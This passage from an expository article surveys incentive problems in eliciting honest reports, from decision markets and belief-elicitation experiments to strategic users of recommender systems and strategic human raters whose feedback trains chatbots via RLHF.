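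This can't happen if the company gives every option some chance of being tried and divides each score by that chance. Suppose the company follows the forecasts 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. An honest expert earns 2/9 on average, because the company will sometimes try solar and pay ten times the usual score for that forecast. An expert who lies about wind still earns 2/9 for solar but loses 0.32 for wind. On average, the expert earns as much as if the company had tried both options. The method resembles drawing the paid question from a full price list, which stops subjects from steering towards better questions.

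The company must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but the payments then become more extreme. With a 10% chance of trying solar, the expert wins or loses 6.67 units if the company does try it, for an average gain of 0.22. With a 1% chance, the expert wins or loses 66.7. The company must also commit to following the random draw, because it will want to ignore any draw that goes against the forecasts. Chen and colleagues prove that no decision market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option without random choice. Even with random choice, the incentive covers only one report at a time, so an expert who will report again may still gain by bluffing.

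*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market by trading securities, with the same average payoffs. A company that needs only a recommendation from one expert can avoid the random choice, for instance by promising the expert a bonus if the chosen investment makes a profit. The expert in the example would then recommend wind, but the company wouldn't learn how likely either option was to succeed.

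### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far the experts have cared only about their scores. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) considers experts who also gain or lose from the decision that their reports inform. For example, a city might ask experts about the risk of a severe storm to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, and one whose land the barriers would spoil may understate it.

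Suppose the city spends $100,000 for each percentage point of risk, and the expert makes one cent on every dollar spent. Overstating the risk by 10 points brings the expert an extra $10,000. If the city pays the expert $250,000 times the quadratic score, the same lie costs the expert $5,000 on average. That leaves a net gain of $5,000, the most the expert can expect from any lie, and the city spends $1 million too much. To limit the exaggeration to one point, the city would have to multiply the score by $2.5 million. No multiple would remove the exaggeration completely, because the expert's average loss grows with the square of the error while the gain grows in direct proportion to it, so a small enough lie is always profitable.

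Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no other payment rule solves this. If the decision is a straight-line function of the average forecast, the worst-case error in the decision is at least roughly

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the experts' total stake, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how steeply spending rises with the forecast, and n is the number of experts. More experts help, but only if their total stake doesn't grow with their number. If each new expert had as much to gain as the others, the error would stay the same. For a range of decision rules, Wüthrich and colleagues come close to this limit with payments that reward accuracy most where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast.

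A large enough budget can eliminate lying if the expert's stake comes from a bribe. Suppose a builder promises the expert a share of everything the city spends. The builder must then pay the expert a share even of the spending that would have happened anyway, and if the scores make the expert hard to influence, the extra business earns the builder less than the bribe costs. If the builder makes ten cents on the dollar and the expert's honest forecast would lead the city to spend $2 million, then under the quadratic rule the builder would stop offering bribes once the city multiplied the score by $1.25 million. If ten experts shared the payments, the total would fall to $125,000.

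Some forecasters can also influence the event. An employee who has bet that a product will be late may delay it. Wüthrich and colleagues cite work from 2009 showing that an organiser may have to pay up to n times as much to remove this temptation for n forecasters. They also cite a 2025 study of prediction markets in which the effects of price manipulation lasted up to 60 days, especially in markets with few traders.

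### Paying people to judge their own answers

Experimenters often give subjects a task and then ask how well they think they did. Paying for the second answer can distort the first. Suppose a subject earns $5 for a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and then up to $20 for stating the chance that it was correct, with a deduction of $20 times the squared error. The subject's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, and one of the other options is obviously wrong. Answering both questions honestly earns $2 + $15.20 = $17.20 on average. Picking the obviously wrong option and reporting a 0% chance earns $20 for sure.

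Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out which questions an experimenter can pay for without this side effect. The question about one multiple-choice answer is among them, given a different payment:

1. The subject states a chance y of having answered correctly.
2. The experimenter draws a number z at random between 0 and 1.
3. If z is above y, the subject wins $20 with probability z. Otherwise, the subject wins $20 if the answer was correct.

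Subjects do best by stating the true chance, because they then get whichever gamble is better. They also earn more when they are more likely to be right. An honest subject now averages $2 + $11.60 = $13.60, while one who deliberately picks the wrong option averages $10.

In general, the experimenter can pay subjects to report how much they expect to earn from the task, or how far short of the best possible choice they expect to fall, without distorting their answers on the task itself. The same is true of asking how much they expect to improve from one part of a test to the next. Paying for answers to other natural questions can cause distortion. Suppose a test has two questions worth $1 each, and a subject thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer to both is A and a 40% chance that it is B. Answering A twice earns the most on average, $1.20, but leaves a 40% chance of getting nothing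 right. Answering A once and B once guarantees one right answer and earns $1. A bonus that rises with the subject's chance of getting at least one right would therefore favour the second plan. Pęski and Stewart prove that on tests like this, no payment can give subjects a strict incentive to be truthful about their chance of reaching a fixed score without distorting some subjects' answers.

The problem affects well-known experiments. In a 2007 study of gender and competition, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund paid subjects a bonus for guessing their rank in a group of four. A subject with little hope of coming first could have secured the bonus by doing badly on purpose and guessing that they ranked last. If the payment doesn't distort the task, experimenters can truthfully tell subjects to do their best and then report what they believe.

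### When explaining the payment makes people less truthful

That kind of advice may matter more than the payment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the *binarized scoring rule*, which many experimenters now prefer because it works for people who dislike risk. A subject's report affects their chance of winning a single prize, here $8. A subject who reports a probability q that an urn is red wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it is red and 1 − q² if it is blue.

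If the true chance of red is 80%, a forecaster who reports it honestly wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning to 83%, which costs the forecaster only eight cents on average. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is.

About 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh took part in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters told them the chance that the computer had picked the red urn, such as eight in ten, and asked them to report it. Subjects then reported the chance twice more after seeing balls drawn from the urn. The first report is the clearest test of accurate reporting because subjects had just been told the right answer. The experimenters always said that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but the versions differed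 in what else subjects learned about the payment.

| What subjects learned about the payment | False first reports, all rounds | When the true chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a description in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
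| All of this, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

Giving subjects full details nearly doubled their rate of false reports, and most of the additional false reports erred towards 50%. In another version, subjects started with no details but saw the chance of winning they had earned after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

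Confusion about the task can't explain the increase, since the task was the same in every version. Measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who would lean towards 50%. Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the false reports under full information came from the task itself, 25% from difficulty in combining the two chances of winning, and 37% from something else about the payment. Some subjects said they liked being safe whichever urn it was. When 162 other people chose between the pairs of chances without any mention of beliefs, most also failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

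The errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment on gender and competition with 142 students. When students weren't given the payment details, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did, and this confidence explained part of men's greater willingness to compete. When students were given the details, the gap was only 4 points and no longer significant, and confidence no longer seemed to explain any of men's greater willingness to compete.

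In their 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the same researchers conclude that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful reports. Hiding the payment details helps, but the researchers are uncomfortable with a payment that works only if people don't understand it. They suggest cruder questions with starker rewards, such as asking which outcome is most likely and paying for a correct guess. The answers are less precise, but they may be enough if the experimenter only needs to know whether a belief is above some threshold.

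### What this does to the bluffing equilibrium

The theory of bluffing assumes that each person's last report is honest and works backwards from there. Danz's subjects had nobody to deceive and knew the right answer, yet two in five of their first reports were false when they could see exactly how the payment worked. A market can't easily hide how it pays, because traders need to know what they stand to win.

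Such errors can easily change Alice's best strategy in the coin game. Suppose Bob has heads and leans towards 50%, reporting 65% instead of the equilibrium 75%. Alice's bluff then earns her about $12 on average instead of $28.77, so she should always be honest. If Bob instead trusts her too much and reports 85%, the bluff earns about $54 and she should bluff every time she has tails. The prediction that she bluffs one time in three is therefore a poor guide to what real people would do. An organiser would also struggle to identify bluffs in the data, since someone may report falsely just to play safe.

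The prediction of immediate honesty is more robust. In the example with two 80% tests, bluffing leaves Alice $27 worse off than honesty even if Bob believes her and responds perfectly. If Bob leans towards 50%, she has less to correct afterwards, so bluffing does even worse. Alice may still lean towards 50% too, but she would have no strategic reason to.

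## Users and raters whose answers train a system

Music and video services treat each click, skip and "like" as information about what to show a user next. Users are therefore answering questions, usually without noticing, whereas a forecaster knows when someone is asking for a probability. Users who realise this may respond to a song in a way meant to influence later recommendations. People who rate a chatbot's answers can also try to influence what they get later, but their ratings change what everyone else gets too.

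### Skipping a video you like

Suppose a service shows a user a cat video that they would enjoy, worth 3 to them. They watch it or skip it, and the service then shows them n more videos. If they watched the first one, these are all cat videos, worth 1 each. If they skipped it, they get a mixture of videos worth 2 each. Watching brings 3 + n and skipping brings 2n, so they should skip the first video whenever n is greater than 3.

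*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example. A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable now, while a strategic user chooses the plan with the highest total enjoyment. The best plan depends on what the user believes about the algorithm. A user who thinks the algorithm counts only "likes" can watch the cat video without pressing the button, for a total of 3 + 2n. Two people with the same tastes may therefore leave different records.

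This is steering, but unlike a buyer who fears the ratchet effect, the user has nothing to hide. They would happily reveal that they like an occasional cat video, and skip this one only because a click would make the service overestimate their interest.

Other users may have to exaggerate to be understood. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a model in which users choose what to watch while the system still knows little about them, and the system then adjusts its recommendations. In equilibrium, the early choices clearly separate people with different tastes. Someone who likes folk and pop equally might skip pop songs at first so that the system doesn't mistake them for a pop fan who occasionally plays folk. According to Cen and colleagues, this exaggeration particularly affects minorities.

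### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, whatever the participant did, so differences between groups could come only from what people believed.

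Half the participants heard that the algorithm would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half heard that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, a third of the participants learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third learned that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information.

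| What participants heard | Change in likes and dislikes | Change in skips within five seconds | Change in other clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | +2.9 | not significant | not significant |
| Listening time matters more | −3.0 | not significant | not significant |
| You will get personal recommendations | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

The first two rows compare participants with those who got no information about the algorithm, and the third compares them with those who expected no recommendations. People pressed "like" or "dislike" for an average of 11.7 songs if they thought those buttons mattered more than listening time, and 6.4 if they thought listening time mattered more. Those who expected recommendations also spent about a fifth less time on each song, as if they were sorting through music instead of enjoying it.

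Information about the algorithm changed participants' behaviour about as much when they expected no recommendations as when they expected some. This doesn't fit the model well, because people who expect no recommendations have no second stage to plan for and so shouldn't care what the algorithm tracks. Cen and colleagues find the result surprising and suggest that participants brought habits from services like Spotify. Participants may also have been trying to help the researchers, but that explains the effect of promised recommendations less well, because each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose and the promise also increased clicks that the instructions never mentioned.

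The experiment also can't show how often people gave false answers. Someone who presses "like" for more of the songs they enjoy gives the algorithm more information, all of which may be true.

### What users say they do on real platforms

The survey after the experiment gives clearer examples of false answers. One participant wrote, "I hated that Blink 182 song", but had given it a like anyway to get more punk music. Others said they withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, kept several YouTube accounts, or used private browsing so that a passing interest wouldn't affect their recommendations. One left disliked videos playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable.

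About 47% of participants described behaving strategically on real platforms, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough, partly because the question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it. Cen and colleagues also had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is the average across those sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

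Some users also try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. One wanted to help users in need reach a larger audience. Such clicks are more like votes than private requests, and so are the ratings that train a chatbot.

### Three raters and an average

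To train a language model on human feedback, a company shows people pairs of answers to the same request and asks which is better. Software then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose, often using a second program that has learned to predict their choices. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

When a company averages numerical ratings, a rater can exaggerate to move the result toward what they want. Suppose Lena, Omar and Priya rate how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, from 0 to 10. Lena wants 2, Omar wants 3 and Priya wants 7, so honest ratings average 4. If Priya says 10, the average rises to 5, closer to the 7 she wants. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes the same temptation to rate everything 0 or 10.

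Lena and Omar can respond by saying 0, which brings the average down to 3⅓. Priya is now worse off than if everyone had been honest. But if she alone went back to 7, the average would fall to 2⅓, so she keeps saying 10.

A rater who only chooses between two answers can exaggerate a preference by choosing too consistently. In the usual statistical model, the strength of a preference is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over the other. Someone who slightly prefers detailed answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time, which implies a strength of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the same rater chooses detailed answers 95% of the time instead, the estimated strength is 2.94, about seven times as high.

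*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when a system combines comparisons from many raters who differ in ways the software can't detect, the result is in effect a Borda count, which gives raters a reason to misreport. A rater can help a favourite answer by ranking its strongest rival below worse answers.

### How far one rater can pull the result

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask how much damage raters can do by lying strategically. A method is *strategyproof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for every rater. They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof, one that adds up the raters' values and one that prioritizes the worst-off rater.

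In the example for the first method, a chatbot can have one of two styles. Style A scores ½ for concision and ½ for warmth, while style B scores ¾ for concision and 0 for warmth. Lena cares only about concision, and Omar only about warmth. Lena lies by claiming to dislike warmth as much as she likes concision.

| Style | Value to Lena | Value to Omar | Honest total | Value Lena claims | Total after her lie |
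|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ |

The lie makes the system choose B, and Lena gets ¾ instead of ½.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one lying rater among many can make the result almost as bad as possible. Suppose ten raters each get a value of 0.1 from style A, for a total of 1. An eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from style B, which nobody else likes. Style B is also full of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to love exclamation marks so much that B seems worth slightly more than A. The system adopts B, so the liar gains 0.01 and the other ten lose their total of 1.

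In this example, the liar can outweigh the ten honest raters because the system lets one person claim a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. If the ten had felt nearly as strongly as the system allowed, the liar could not have outweighed them.

Making the method strategyproof can also greatly reduce the total value raters get from the chosen answer. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, and any favourite only about 1. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can always find such a compromise. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, every strategyproof method sometimes achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible total, even if it uses chance and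 has unlimited data.

### Using the median

If the company in the first example used the median rating instead of the average, the chatbot's level of detail would be 3, even if Priya said 10 to raise it or Lena said 0 to lower it. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to comparisons. Their algorithm estimates how much each rater cares about each quality, such as concision or warmth, and takes the median for each quality separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data. In the exclamation mark example, ten of the eleven raters don't care about exclamation marks, so the median is zero whatever the liar says.

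Raters may still gain a little by lying, because estimation errors can put the median on the wrong side of zero. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each quality independently of the others. If more concision means less warmth, a rater can lie about one to get more of the other. Suppose the system must choose between styles A and B above, and three raters give concision and warmth these weights:

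| | Concision | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 1 | 0.4 |
| Omar | 0.5 | 0 |
| Priya | 0.5 | 1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With these medians, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.375, so the system chooses A. If Lena claims not to care about warmth, the median for warmth falls to 0 and B wins. That raises her value from 0.7 to 0.75 and lowers the total for all three from 1.7 to 1.5. Similar trade-offs arise in real chatbots, for instance between brevity and completeness.

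Even honest raters may get a poor result, because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose five of eleven raters want more humour, with a weight of 1, and six want slightly less, with a weight of −0.1. The average weight is 0.4, so more humour would be better for the group. But the median is −0.1, so the system removes as much humour as it can.

Kleine Buening and colleagues say that this loss shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of raters. Their proof relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average in large groups. The lemma holds when opinions are spread evenly around the average but fails in lopsided cases like this one, where the median and average stay 0.5 apart however many raters join in the same proportions. Estimation errors can also cause a loss, and the upper bound on that loss grows with k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons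 each rater makes. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that bound the same.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two simpler rules. The first holds a separate majority vote on each two-way choice the system will face. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a strong preference counts for no more than a weak one. The second follows a single rater, drawn at random. Both rules are strategyproof if a rater's total value is the sum of their values over all the choices. But the humour example shows what a majority vote can lose, and in the ten-favourites case, following a random rater would achieve a total of only about 1.

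Wojtowicz and colleagues take each rater's reported preferences as given, so they avoid the estimation problem that makes the median rule only approximately strategyproof. They illustrate their methods with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. These data show who would gain or lose under each rule, but not whether people would answer honestly.

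### Giving accurate raters more weight

If the company can later check which answer was right, it can give more weight to raters with a good record. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a navigation app that asks drivers whether a road is congested. Road sensors provide the answer later, and the app adjusts each driver's weight.

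The wrong rule for adjusting weights rewards exaggeration. Suppose a driver gets a weight of 1 if their stated probability is within 0.2 of the outcome (1 for congestion, 0 for none), ½ if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who believes there is a 60% chance of congestion can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report 60%, but 0.6 if they report 80%.

Hao and Duan instead multiply each weight by

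1 − α × (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small number. This is the quadratic scoring rule in another form, so honesty gives the highest expected weight. With five raters and 100 rounds, their formula sets α at about 0.12. The driver's weight then falls by an average of 2.9% after an honest answer and 3.4% after saying 80%.

They also prove that the system's average error approaches that of the best rater, but the guarantee is useful only after many rounds. With five raters and 100 rounds, it allows an average squared error up to 0.27 above the best rater's, while always predicting 50% would give an error of only 0.25. The allowed gap falls to 0.027 after 10,000 rounds, which would take almost two centuries at the weekly pace they suggest. In their 2024 simulation, the weights sorted five raters by accuracy within 100 rounds, but both the raters' preferences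 and the correct answers were randomly generated.

Different rules work for these raters because they want weight for its own sake. Hao and Duan find that honesty isn't the best strategy under the median in their 2024 model, because raters want the system to pick their answer and so all converge on the same number. The median does work for a rater like Priya, who wants the result to be close to her own view. But she could exploit the weighting rule by earning a high weight with honest answers and then lying on the questions she cares about most. The rule also can't be used when nobody can check the answer later, such as when raters judge which of two poems is better.

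### What people have actually done

These papers on raters rely on proofs and simulations, and contain no observations of people lying to influence a language model. The closest evidence comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make offers. Across five experiments, these people changed their decisions to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from it later. They continued to do so when they played again and knew that they were no longer training anything. A purely strategic player would have stopped then, so the behaviour seems to reflect habit and a concern for fairness as well as planning.

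Professional raters may also misreport to keep their jobs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that when OpenAI chose raters for its InstructGPT models, it counted it against candidates if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A candidate who knew this could improve their chances by guessing what the researchers thought. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk lied in screening questions, for instance about their experience, to get better-paid tasks. Those workers lied about themselves, though, and not about which answer they preferred.

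Strategic ratings would be hard to recognise in real data because honest ones are erratic. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, so a one-sided pattern of errors doesn't prove that raters are answering strategically. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests checking chatbot users by showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model. This could catch careless users, but it might also penalise someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style.

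Most people whose answers train a system may not think about the training at all. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most of them didn't read how the training would work. Those who skipped the explanation behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read it, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation changed behaviour about as much as a brief one.
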